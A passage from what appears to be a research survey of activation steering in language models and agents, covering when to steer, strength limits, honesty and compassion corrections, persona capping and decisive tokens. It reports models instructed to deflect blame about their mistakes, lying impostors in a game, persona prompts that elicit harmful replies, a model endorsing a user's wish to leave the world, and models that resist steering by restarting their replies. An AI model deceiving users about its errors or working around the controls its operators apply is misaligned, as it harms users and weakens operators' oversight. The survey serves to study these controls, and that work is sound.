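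The researchers tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on four sets of short reasoning questions. The edit raised accuracy in 20 of the 24 combinations and beat ordinary activation steering in 19. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 74.3% to 79.3% on science questions, while activation steering left it at 74.2%. On grade-school arithmetic, no model gained as much as one point. The larger Llama 3.1 70B improved from 66.2% to 73.6% on harder mathematics problems. Replies became much longer, with the average for Llama 3.1 8B rising from 156 tokens to 297. The edit added almost no computing time, whereas activation steering slowed generation from about 10 milliseconds per token to about 15.

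One edit can influence a reply of about 300 tokens. It may work mainly by getting the model to open with something like "Step 1", which makes a second step likely to follow. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that editing only the values can also work. Changing only the middle third of the layers gave the full effect on a Qwen model and 92% of it on a Llama model.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, change the cache in the usual way, but steer only the first two and last two prompt tokens. They train both the vector and its strength for steering these four tokens. The task was to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a reply that still answered the question. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the concept, the answer and fluency, steering four tokens scored 1.10 with Qwen2.5-32B, and steering every token scored 0.98. The gap was smaller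 with two Gemma 2 models. The main benefit of steering fewer tokens was that the model kept more of its other abilities. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97% of a set of arithmetic problems without steering, 79% with four tokens steered and 7% with every token steered.

### How much steering each position tolerates

Comparisons of timing usually steer with the same strength at every position, but a model can stay coherent under much stronger steering at some positions than at others. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the strength at four sets of positions until most replies became incoherent. They again steered towards mentioning a concept, using Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat with replies of at most 32 tokens.

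| Tokens steered | Strength at breakdown, Gemma-2B-IT | Strength at breakdown, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The number of steered tokens doesn't explain this pattern. With a 20-token prompt, Gemma broke down at a total push of 20 × 5 = 100 when every prompt token was steered, while the limit for output tokens allows up to 32 × 50 = 1,600. A likely reason is that steering the whole prompt distorts the question, and everything the model writes then depends on the distorted version, whereas steering only the output leaves the question intact. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a result from Bao and colleagues fits it. Steering the full prompt produced the concept most reliably, but its overall scores were among the lowest of all the positions they tried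 because the replies were of lower quality.

The high limit for the last prompt token is easier to understand. Zhu and Zhu derive the strength β that makes steering one token j roughly equivalent, for a single attention head, to steering a set of tokens S at strength α:

β = α·(Σ<sub>i∈S</sub> a<sub>i</sub>) / a<sub>j</sub>

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the attention weight that a later token gives to token i. If the later token attends equally to 20 prompt tokens, steering one of them takes 20 times the strength. The limits in the table differ by factors of 10 and 16, which are at least of the same order of magnitude. However, the formula compares strengths that have equal effects, while the table shows the strengths at which the text breaks down.

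A higher limit doesn't mean a larger effect either, since a position might tolerate strong steering because steering there does little. A limit measured over 32 tokens may also be too high for an agent that writes thousands.

### Why decoding-only steering failed in the agent study

Yap's result seems to contradict much other work. The 2023 Llama 2 study did not steer the model while it read the prompt, and still changed its behaviour. Eshraghi and colleagues steer emotion and toxicity token by token while models such as Gemma 2 2B generate text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) treats steering only the reply as one of two standard options. Yap's agent study differs from these in several ways, and no experiment has varied those differences one at a time.

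Yap used the same steering strengths for prefill and decoding. In the models that Gao and colleagues tested, output tokens could tolerate 10 to 16 times as much steering as whole prompts. If Qwen 3.5 is similar, α = 2 was near the limit for the prompt and far below the limit for the output. Decoding-only steering left the share of runs without a tool call at the unsteered level of 38%, which supports this. However, the evidence that tolerance differs comes from two other models, and nobody has tried decoding-only steering at higher strengths on Qwen 3.5.

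**Early commitment.** The agent's choice between asking and acting may depend on the first few tokens of its reply, and steering applied only during decoding starts too late to affect the first one. Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes support the idea that the model leans toward one option early. They steered the model both while it read the prompt and during decoding, so their experiment doesn't test whether steering only during decoding is too late.

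**Type of behaviour.** A cheerful or toxic tone depends on many word choices, so steering during decoding has many chances to affect it. Deciding to ask the user a question is closer to a single choice. This explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require steering both kinds of behaviour in the same model, only during decoding.

**Architecture.** Yap favours this explanation, but it is untested because the study covers only one model. It is also open to doubt because recurrent layers update their state after written tokens as well as prompt tokens, so steering during decoding changes the state too.

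Yap derived the vectors from activations at the last token of each example prompt, while the model was still reading. Bao and colleagues found that the best directions for steering a few prompt tokens differ from the best ones for steering every token. A vector derived during reading may therefore work poorly during decoding, and vice versa. This evidence is only indirect, since they did not train vectors for decoding alone.

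The software may process the whole conversation again before each reply, as some servers seem to do with newly written text. Prefill-only steering would then act at every step, even on text the agent wrote earlier, while the effects of decoding-only steering would carry over between steps only through the words the agent wrote. Yap defines prefill-only steering as acting "only during prompt processing", which doesn't show whether the software reprocessed the conversation.

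Strength and early commitment seem the most likely explanations, because each has some direct evidence from other models. Both could be true, since a higher strength might overcome an early leaning, much as steering throughout the reasoning reversed many of Qwen3-4B's decisions. Until someone tests this, Yap's result is a good reason to include the prompt when steering an agent's willingness to act, but it isn't evidence that steering during decoding fails in general.

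### Whether the effect fades as tool results accumulate

An intervention on the first prompt competes with everything that arrives afterwards. In the earlier example of a 40-step run, the 2,000-token prompt is the whole context at the start and less than 5% of it at the end. If attention were spread evenly, the prompt's share of attention would shrink in the same proportion. Attention is uneven in practice, but in the LLaMA2 measurements described earlier, the system prompt also received less attention as outside text came in.

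In recurrent layers, the change itself can decay. If λ averaged 0.999, about half of the change would be left after 700 tokens, the length of one tool result in the example. The model sets λ separately for each token, so the change could decay much more slowly or quickly than this.

No published study appears to have measured this fading directly, by steering only the first prompt and tracking the effect from step to step. Yap's runs had several steps, up to five, but the reported results are totals for whole runs. Zhu and Zhu found that steering at the start of a reply could still influence the format of the final answer after the model had reasoned through a mathematics problem. They leave longer outputs and tasks with several stages to future work.

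The closest test is by Bao and colleagues, who used arithmetic prompts of about 1,000 tokens instead of the usual 13 to 21. On these longer prompts, steering four prompt tokens had a weaker overall effect than steering every token on Gemma 2 2B (0.39 against 0.70) and Gemma 2 9B (0.58 against 0.75), but a stronger effect on Qwen2.5-32B (1.08 against 0.90). A small early change may therefore persist better in larger models, though three models are too few to be sure. The test is also easier than an agent's run because two of the four steered tokens came right before the reply. In a long run, thousands of tokens of tool results would separate the steered prompt from the agent's later decisions.

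An operator could make up for fading by also steering every tool result. But that would mean steering whole blocks of input, and the models Gao and colleagues tested broke down at low steering strengths when steered this way. Steering only the last token before each reply would affect about 40 tokens in the 40-step example, each just before a new decision.

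## Keeping an intervention on throughout generation

If an operator steers only the first prompt, the later steps of a run depend on that effect carrying over. To avoid this, the operator can keep steering for as long as the model writes. The simplest way is to shift every token's activations by the same amount. The operator can also start with a strong shift and weaken it as the reply goes on, or check every token and correct only those whose activations have gone too far in the wrong direction. The evidence comes mostly from conversations of up to 15 turns with models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, and from short answers by smaller models. None of it comes from long runs with tools.

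### A constant push at every token

A constant push adds the same vector α·v to every activation, regardless of its original value. It needs no rule for choosing tokens, so it is the usual baseline for more selective methods.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tested steering on Llama-3.3-70B with system prompts that told the model to behave badly. In the honesty scenarios, the model played an agent that had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the system prompt told it to deflect when an affected user asked about the mistake. In the compassion scenarios, the system prompt told it to be dismissive towards people who described emotional problems. An AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, depending on the scenario, and separately for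 coherence.

The steering vector's length was equal to the gap between the average honest and average dishonest activations, measured along the steering direction. The best α for honesty was 4, so the researchers shifted the activation at every token by four times that gap. For compassion, the best α was 2. The table shows average scores for single replies.

| Condition | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
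| Bad system prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 |
| Bad system prompt, reply steered | 38 | 62 |
| Bad system prompt, prompt and reply steered | 75 | 78 |
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 |

Steering only the reply closed about a fifth of the gap for honesty and two-thirds of it for compassion. The second model in the study, Qwen3.6-27B, showed almost the same split. This fits one possible explanation for Yap's result, that steering only the reply works better on tone than on single decisions, such as whether to admit a mistake. The support is indirect because the two traits were also steered with different vectors and strengths. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt helps because it weakens the bad instructions before the model starts to reply.

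Constant steering was also sensitive to the choice of layer and strength. In the compassion test, layer 29 worked best, but high strengths beyond layer 30 sharply reduced coherence. Raising the strength from 2, the best setting, to 4 increased the average reply from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

### A push that weakens over time

Some behaviours may only need a push at the start. A model that begins to solve a problem step by step will probably continue that way, and further steering could then get in the way of the solution. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, tested this with a strength that falls with each token:

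α<sub>t</sub> = α / (1 + ω·t)<sup>k</sup>

Here t is the number of tokens the model has already written in its reply, α is the starting strength, and ω and k control how quickly the push fades. Setting k to 0 gives constant steering. With α = 400 and ω = 0.5, which Xie used in tests of different values of k, the strength falls as follows:

| Tokens already written | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
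| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 267 | 119 | 79 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 133 | 15 | 5 |
| 8 | 80 | 3 | 0.6 |

After each push, the method typically rescales the activation to its original length, so that only its direction changes. The steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. Xie chose a single feature that was active only when the prompt contained worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.

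Xie tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Under constant steering at a high strength of 600, the 2B model wrote "Since Since Since" and never reached an answer. At 200, it kept some of its accuracy but still did worse than with steering that faded. Xie tried only a few constant strengths, so much weaker constant steering might have done better.

The fading push roughly doubled or tripled the percentage of correct answers:

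| Condition | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 22.3 |
| Fading push | 16.8 | 49.1 |
| One word added to the prompt, no steering | 16.4 | 48.7 |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt, no steering | 27.2 | 69.6 |

Fast fading worked best. On the 9B model, k = 3 and k = 4 gave higher accuracy than k = 1 and k = 2, with k = 3 best on GSM8K and k = 4 best on another set of word problems.

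This seems to be because the schedule works mainly by determining the opening words, which the model then tends to build on. Adding the word "Since" to the 2B model's prompt, or "to" to the 9B model's, worked almost as well as steering (third row of the table). With k = 4, about three-quarters of the total push falls on the first token, however long the reply is. In practice, the schedule is much closer to a single intervention at the start of the reply than to continuous steering.

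Constant steering worked well in Xie's formatting tasks. Gemma 2 9B never wrote entirely in lower case unprompted. It did so in 80% of cases with a written instruction, and in 91% to 96% with constant steering, depending on the vector. A lower-case rule applies to every word, whereas step-by-step reasoning can start with one word. This may be why constant steering suited formatting and fading steering suited reasoning, but Xie didn't test fading steering on formatting.

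An agent's operator would also have to decide when to restart the schedule. If t counted tokens from the start of the run, the push would end long before the first tool call. If t restarted at every step, a push with α = 400 and k = 4 would stay above a strength of 1 for only seven tokens per step, or 280 of the 12,000 tokens the agent writes in the 40-step example. Nobody has reported testing either version on an agent.

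### Corrections that act only past a threshold

A constant push moves tokens that are already honest as far as dishonest ones. Herbster and colleagues designed two methods that avoid this by first measuring how honest each token is. The measure is the projection ρ = h·u, where h is the token's activation and u is the steering direction scaled to length 1. Higher values of ρ mean more honest. A simple classifier, trained on the activations of honest and dishonest replies, sets a boundary b between the two. Both methods leave a token unchanged if ρ ≥ b.

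If ρ is below b, steer-to-target moves the token to a fixed position s:

h' = h + (s − ρ)·u, where s = μ + α·σ

Here μ is the average projection of honest replies and σ their standard deviation, so α sets how far beyond the honest average the token ends up. Steer-to-mirror instead reflects the token across the boundary:

h' = h + 2α·(b − ρ)·u

With α = 1, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it. A larger α sends it further.

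Suppose the boundary is at 1 and the projections of honest replies average 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A token has a projection of −1, which is 2 below the boundary. With α = 2, the target is 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 5, so steer-to-target adds 6. Steer-to-mirror with α = 1 adds 2 × 2 = 4, which moves the token to 3. The table also shows two more tokens and, for comparison, a constant push of 4.

| Projection before | After constant push | After steer-to-target | After steer-to-mirror |
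|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The two new methods differ most on the middle token, which is just below the boundary. Steer-to-target moves it by 4.2, while steer-to-mirror moves it by 0.4.

The experiments used much higher strengths than this example. For honesty on Llama, the best α for steer-to-target was 36, which puts the target 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average. (The standard deviation comes from averages over whole replies, which vary less than individual tokens.) The best α for steer-to-mirror was 4, which moves a token from below the boundary to seven times as far above it. Both were the highest values the researchers tried, so even higher values might have worked better.

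Checking every token costs almost nothing. Llama-3.3-70B took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without either method.

### Honesty and compassion over several turns

Herbster and colleagues then tested all three methods in longer conversations. They gave one copy of Llama-3.3-70B the bad system prompt and steered it on every token, including those in the prompt. A second, unsteered copy played the user.

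The honesty test had 20 scenarios of 5 turns each. The steered model played someone responsible for a serious failure, such as publishing a working access key to a company's cloud account. In each turn, the user asked about a different part of the failure and pressed harder if the model left something out. All three methods restored honesty to nearly the level of a model with an honest system prompt, and replies stayed coherent.

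The compassion test had 40 conversations of 10 turns, in which an emotionally overwhelmed user looked for support. All three methods restored compassion here too. Coherence declined over the conversation under constant steering but held up under the two threshold methods.

The methods differed more clearly in how much repetition they caused. The researchers counted how many sentences closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and how many four-word sequences had appeared before. Both measures rise in any long conversation, so the researchers compared each method with unsteered conversations. Constant steering caused the most repetition in both tests, steer-to-target came second, and steer-to-mirror caused the least. Repetition within single replies also grew in the compassion test. Under constant steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth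 turn. Since models tend to continue patterns in their context, early repetition can lead to more.

These are some of the longest tests of continuous steering, and the results are encouraging about how well its effect persists. But they don't cover everything an agent's operator would want to know. The bad instructions were in place from the first turn, so the tests didn't include a model that drifts away from good behaviour over time. The steering also never stopped, so the tests can't show whether its effect would continue afterward. And because the researchers chose the steering strengths using single replies, weaker constant steering might still have restored compassion while making the model repeat itself less.

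A further test, closer to an agent's work, used a version of the game *Among Us* played by language models, in which two "impostors" usually lie to the other players to win. When the researchers steered only the impostors towards honesty, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with steer-to-target and to 80% with steer-to-mirror. Herbster and colleagues attribute these gains to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduced the model's abilities. But steer-to-target did reduce them in the researchers' own capability tests, so the 95% may partly reflect impostors that played worse.

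### What continuous correction costs in capability

Those tests included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Without steering, Llama-3.3-70B answered 82.2% of the questions correctly. With each method at its best strength for the trait, the scores were as follows:

| Method | Steered towards honesty | Steered towards compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push | about 69 | about 75 |
| Steer-to-target | 65.8 | 78.3 |
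| Steer-to-mirror | 78.9 | 82.1 |

Steer-to-target did worse than a constant push when steering Llama towards honesty, although a threshold should leave ordinary text unchanged. This is because exam questions and other neutral prompts produce many activations below the boundary on Llama's honesty direction, even though they aren't dishonest. Steer-to-target moves all of these activations to its distant target. Steer-to-mirror moves them less because many are only slightly below the boundary.

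Honesty steering with steer-to-target left Qwen3.6-27B's abilities intact, so the problem depends on the model as well as the method. An operator could check for it in advance by running ordinary work through the model and counting how many tokens fall below the boundary. For an agent, that check should include tool results such as logs and source code, which look very different from the replies used to train the classifier.

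### Capping drift in the assistant's character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a threshold correction against drift that develops during a conversation. They first had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They averaged each model's activations for each character, then subtracted the average over all characters from the average in its normal assistant mode. The result is a direction called the "Assistant Axis", and a low projection on it means that the model has moved away from its usual character.

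To measure drift, the researchers had a commercial model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. They averaged the projection over all conversations at each turn. The models stayed within their normal range in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three commercial models played the user.

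The drift depended heavily on what the user had just written. A statistical model that used only the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the language model's earlier position, though they note that the message depends on the conversation so far. If they are right, a one-off correction to the persona would not last long, because the next emotional or probing message could move the language model again.

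Their correction, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection:

h' = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum projection. If τ is 5 and a token's projection is 3, then min(3 − 5, 0) = −2, so the method adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. A token with a projection of 6 doesn't change. Capping is therefore like steer-to-target with the target set at the minimum, so tokens just below the minimum barely move.

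The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in a large sample of normal and role-playing replies, close to the normal assistant's average. Many ordinary replies probably fall slightly below that average, so the cap would make small changes to them. Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best results came from capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, from the middle of the network onwards. The researchers did not report a best setting for Gemma.

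Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character and then asked it for something harmful. Capping reduced the share of harmful replies by nearly 60%. Without capping, the prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third of replies would still be harmful with it. Capping did not reduce overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. But the researchers picked the best settings using these same tests, so the results on new prompts might be somewhat worse.

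The 60% figure comes from single prompts. For longer conversations, the researchers replayed a few that had gone wrong, with the user's messages unchanged and the cap applied at every token. In one, a user came to believe they were discovering a theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. The original Qwen model encouraged the belief, while the capped model stayed measured and suggested healthier behaviour. In another, a user became attached to Llama and then hinted at suicide. The original model endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

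Replaying fixed messages makes the two versions easy to compare, but the user in the replay can't react to the better replies. A real user might have calmed down or pushed harder. There were also few cases, and the researchers chose them because they had gone wrong.

Capping may matter less for a coding agent, since coding conversations caused little drift along this axis. The axis also measures character, not adherence to a goal, so an agent could abandon its assigned goal, as in the trading simulations, while remaining a polite and typical assistant. Capping could in principle work with a direction that tracks the goal, but researchers would first have to find one that stays reliable over a long run.

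### When the model returns to its task anyway

Steering can lose its effect even when it stays on throughout generation. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) found that a model sometimes flags its own reply as wrong and starts again while the steering is still on. The paper calls this endogenous steering resistance.

Researchers asked five models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to organise a closet, while steering every generated token towards an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It began with people standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation. An AI judge scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

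When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8% of them. The improvement rate was below 1% for Llama 3.1 8B and for Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 replies. Only Llama-3.3-70B showed much resistance, so the data aren't enough to tell whether size, architecture or training is responsible. The rates also exclude recoveries in which a model returned to the subject without saying so.

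Resistance was most common when the intervention was strong enough to take the reply off topic but too weak to make it incoherent. Increasing the strength would therefore reduce resistance mainly by making the reply incoherent.

To test whether the model was detecting the steering itself, McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings that steering had produced and gave them to an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B as the start of its reply. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and improved in about 95% of those. When steered on the same source prompts, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases and improved in about half of those. So off-topic text in the model's own reply is enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

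Why the model stays on topic after the correction is harder to explain. In 447 of these episodes, the researchers compared steered text that followed different openings. The text scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic opening, and 54.5 when the model was continuing from its own correction. Relevant text in the context evidently helps the model resist the steering, but it accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the correction's particular wording or from some internal process, and the experiment can't separate these.

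The risk of using constant steering to keep an agent safe depends on how visible the effect is. Steering towards cooking in an answer about closets produces text that is obviously out of place, but steering towards honesty or caution usually produces text that fits the task, so the model is probably less likely to start again. McKenzie and colleagues did not test this kind of steering and list it as an open question.

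Small rates can add up in long runs. If an agent had an independent 3.8% chance of overriding the steering at each of 40 steps, 79% of runs would include at least one override. This is only an illustration, because the 3.8% comes from irrelevant steering at strengths chosen to derail the model.

Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of replies with a successful correction from 3.8% to 14.8%. Instructions to stay on task are common in agents' system prompts. They could help an agent recover from an unwanted push, but they might also weaken a push that its operator wants.

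### Transfer to a reasoning model

A constant intervention that works on one model may do little on a closely related one. Liu and Sreedhar's *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained to reason at length before answering. The test questions were ones that tend to lead people into well-known errors of judgement, such as ignoring how common something is when estimating its probability.

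The researchers found a direction that separated biased from unbiased processing and added it throughout generation. On the three types of question where the models were most vulnerable, the instruction-tuned model's rate of tempting wrong answers fell smoothly from 69% at α = −5 to 31% at α = +5, with no incoherent replies. In the reasoning model, the same procedure changed the rate by at most 5 percentage points, with no consistent trend, at the layer where they tested the full range of α. They tried four layers, including the one where the bias was easiest to detect.

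A simple classifier could still read the distinction from the reasoning model's activations, so a loss of that distinction doesn't explain the result. Detecting a trait in a model therefore doesn't mean that pushing along the same direction will control it. The strength may have been too low for the second model, whose activations could respond differently to a push of the same size. Long reasoning might also give the model more chances to correct a biased start. Liu and Sreedhar did not establish the cause, and they say their results don't rule out calibrated, dynamic or multi-layer steering.

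Steering can still work in reasoning models and after further training. Esakkiraja and colleagues used it to change many tool decisions in two reasoning models, though with vectors and strengths chosen for those models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering vectors trained on one model often kept part of their effect in a closely matched one. Herbster and colleagues took an honesty vector from the original Llama-3.3-70B and found that it still worked after they fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, a kind of training that can cause broader misbehaviour. After the fine-tuning, honesty on a standard benchmark fell from 56% to 46%, and the two threshold methods raised it to 79% and 75%.

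An existing vector therefore may or may not keep working when an operator moves an agent to a new version of its model. Its direction, layer and strength all need testing again on the new model. For a reasoning model, the test should cover the final decisions as well as the reasoning written before them.

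## Which moments in a run decide its outcome

If a few tokens decide the outcome of a run, an operator could steer the model at only those tokens. There is good evidence that such tokens exist when a model answers a mathematics problem in one reply. The evidence for agents is thinner, and in the most detailed study, most failures had no single decisive step.

A moment can also predict an outcome without influencing it. An error message at step 30 of a coding run suggests the run may fail, but the agent may have made the underlying mistake at step 8, and hiding the message would not fix the code. To show that a moment affects the outcome, researchers have to change it and see whether the outcome changes.

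### Replacing tokens where two models differ

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, looked for decisive tokens by comparing a reasoning model with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. The small Qwen3-0.6B-Base answered questions from six mathematics benchmarks. At each token, the researchers compared its predictions with those of the larger reasoning model Qwen3-8B by calculating their cross-entropy:

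s<sub>t</sub> = −Σ<sub>y</sub> p<sub>b</sub>(y)·log p<sub>r</sub>(y)

Here p<sub>b</sub>(y) and p<sub>r</sub>(y) are the probabilities that the base model and the reasoning model give to y as the next token. The score is high when tokens that are likely under the base model are unlikely under the reasoning model.

About 8% of the tokens accounted for the salient disagreement between the two models. The highest-scoring 1% were most common about 5% of the way through a reply, and by 20% they were only slightly more common than if they had been spread evenly. Among the tokens the researchers could classify, planning words such as "first", "so" and "check" made up 14% of this top group and 2% overall. The word list is crude, since it counts "so" and "if" as planning wherever they appear. High scores also tended to fall where the base model was uncertain. This is partly because the score is a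 cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence between the two models plus the base model's uncertainty.

The researchers then let Qwen3-8B take over for a single token whenever the score passed a fixed threshold and was also far above its average for the previous 64 tokens. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks.

| Who writes the reply | Tokens replaced | Accuracy (%) | Solved in at least one of 8 attempts (%) |
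|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base alone | 0% | 13.0 | 36.0 |
| With help at random positions | 25% | 26.4 | 55.2 |
| With help only at the beginning | 25% | 25.7 | 58.4 |
| With help at high-scoring tokens | 4% | 29.1 | 61.4 |
| With help at high-scoring tokens | 13% | 52.4 | 80.0 |
| Reasoning version of Qwen3-0.6B | – | 43.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 78.1 | 87.3 |

Replacing 4% of tokens at the right positions worked better than replacing 25% at random or at the beginning. With 7% to 8% replaced, the base model matched its reasoning version when both had eight attempts at each problem. With 13% replaced, 152 of 400 problems went from unsolved to solved in eight attempts, and only 3 went from solved to unsolved.

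How much of the gap this closed depends on the measure and the model used for comparison. The paper's main figures are 91% with 4% of tokens replaced and 157% with 13%, using the eight-attempt measure and comparing against the small reasoning model. Measured by accuracy and compared with the 8B model that supplied the tokens, the same replacements closed about 25% and 61% of the gap. The share of tokens needed also varies between models. With Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model of the same size, replacing 3% of tokens closed 21% of the gap on the eight-attempt measure, and closing 91% required replacing 20%.

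### The right moment and the right token

Each of these replacements combines a well-chosen moment with a better choice of token. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by comparing Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for correct answers. On 120 problems from the AIME contest, the base model scored 10.0% and the RL model 19.3%. Using the RL model's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of tokens, raised the base model's score to 18.4%.

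All of these replies began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. Forcing only that word gave a score of 13.2%. Forcing it and then using the base model's own top choice at later disagreements gave 14.7%. So most of the later gain came from what the RL model chose, and little from acting at those moments. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar control. Correcting 1% to 4% of tokens reproduced the RL model's accuracy, while random alternatives from the base model's 20 most likely tokens brought no improvement.

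*Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes the opposite swap. Changing a small share of the tokens in an RL-trained Qwen2.5 32B's replies back to the base model's choices cut performance to the base model's level or below. Together, these experiments show that the tokens where the models differ affect the answer rather than just predict it.

They show this only for the tokens as a group. Replies in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% means roughly 250 replacements per reply, some of which may have made no difference. This is also a lot of help from a better model, which a fixed steering vector could not supply.

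### Fixing the first two tokens

Opening tokens are the easiest to control because the operator knows in advance where they are. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) reported that setting two of these tokens could bring a base model close to its RL-trained version. For Olmo-3-7B, the tokens were a full stop with a blank line, then "Okay", and they raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised it from 72% to 87%.

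The researchers chose each opening from 20 that the model was already likely to write. They picked the one after which repeated attempts at a problem most often reached the same answer, so they didn't need to know which answers were correct. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

An opening seems to work because the model has learned to associate it with reasoning. "Okay" begins 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo's training data. When the researchers replaced that word with "chicken" throughout the data and retrained the model, opening with "Chicken" gave 37% accuracy, compared with 2% for the model trained on the unedited data.

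Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy in this test from 38% to between 69% and 71%. Inserting it at the start of paragraphs three to six, once the reply had taken a different course, lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

The opening mattered less in the AIME study, where "Alright" closed 35% of the gap and later replacements closed another 56%. The two studies used different models, RL training and limits on reply length (8,192 tokens in the AIME study and 31,744 in the other). Any of these could explain the difference in results.

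A fixed opening can also influence a long reply. With Olmo-3-7B, two tokens influenced replies that averaged 6,700 tokens. But those replies weren't interrupted by tool results or messages, which might have weakened the opening's influence.

### Steering only where a reasoning model would differ

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to activations. They sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of behaviour, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a steering vector for the matching base model.

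The base model then solved mathematics problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. The researchers intervened only when the two models predicted different next tokens. In those cases, a classifier identified the behaviour from the reasoning model's activation, and the researchers added the corresponding vector to the base model's activations. A small network set the steering strength.

| Reasoning models | Training | Tokens steered | Average share of the gap closed |
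|---|---|---|---|
| Four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, 0.5B to 32B | RL | 5–12% | 76% |
| Four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, 1.5B to 32B | Imitating a stronger model's reasoning | 12–24% | 11% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then RL | 22–29% | 20% |

The figure for the imitation-trained ("distilled") models may be a little high, since their individual results average about 8%. The two smallest gained nothing, while the 14B and 32B models closed 15% to 20% of the gap.

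The clearest comparison is between two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with RL and the other distilled. The base model scored 61% on MATH-500, and both reasoning models scored at least 96%. Steering the base model raised its score to 82% when guided by the RL model, but only to 66% when guided by the distilled model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while imitation teaches new behaviours that steering can't produce. They acknowledge that better steering vectors might have worked for the distilled models.

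The positions mattered here too, though less in the larger of the two models tested. With an RL-trained guide, the full method closed about 77% of the gap at both 1.5B and 32B. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap at 32B and made the 1.5B model slightly worse than it was with no steering. Steering in random directions at the right positions made both models worse. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, which is much shorter than an agent's run.

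### Where coding agents lose a task

In an agent's run, researchers can test a moment by restarting from it many times. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench tasks. The runs were 40 to 100 steps long. The researchers rebuilt the state of the files after a given step, handed the agent its recorded history and let it continue with fresh random choices. The share of continuations that succeeded gives V(h<sub>t</sub>), the agent's chance of success after step t. The loss at a step is

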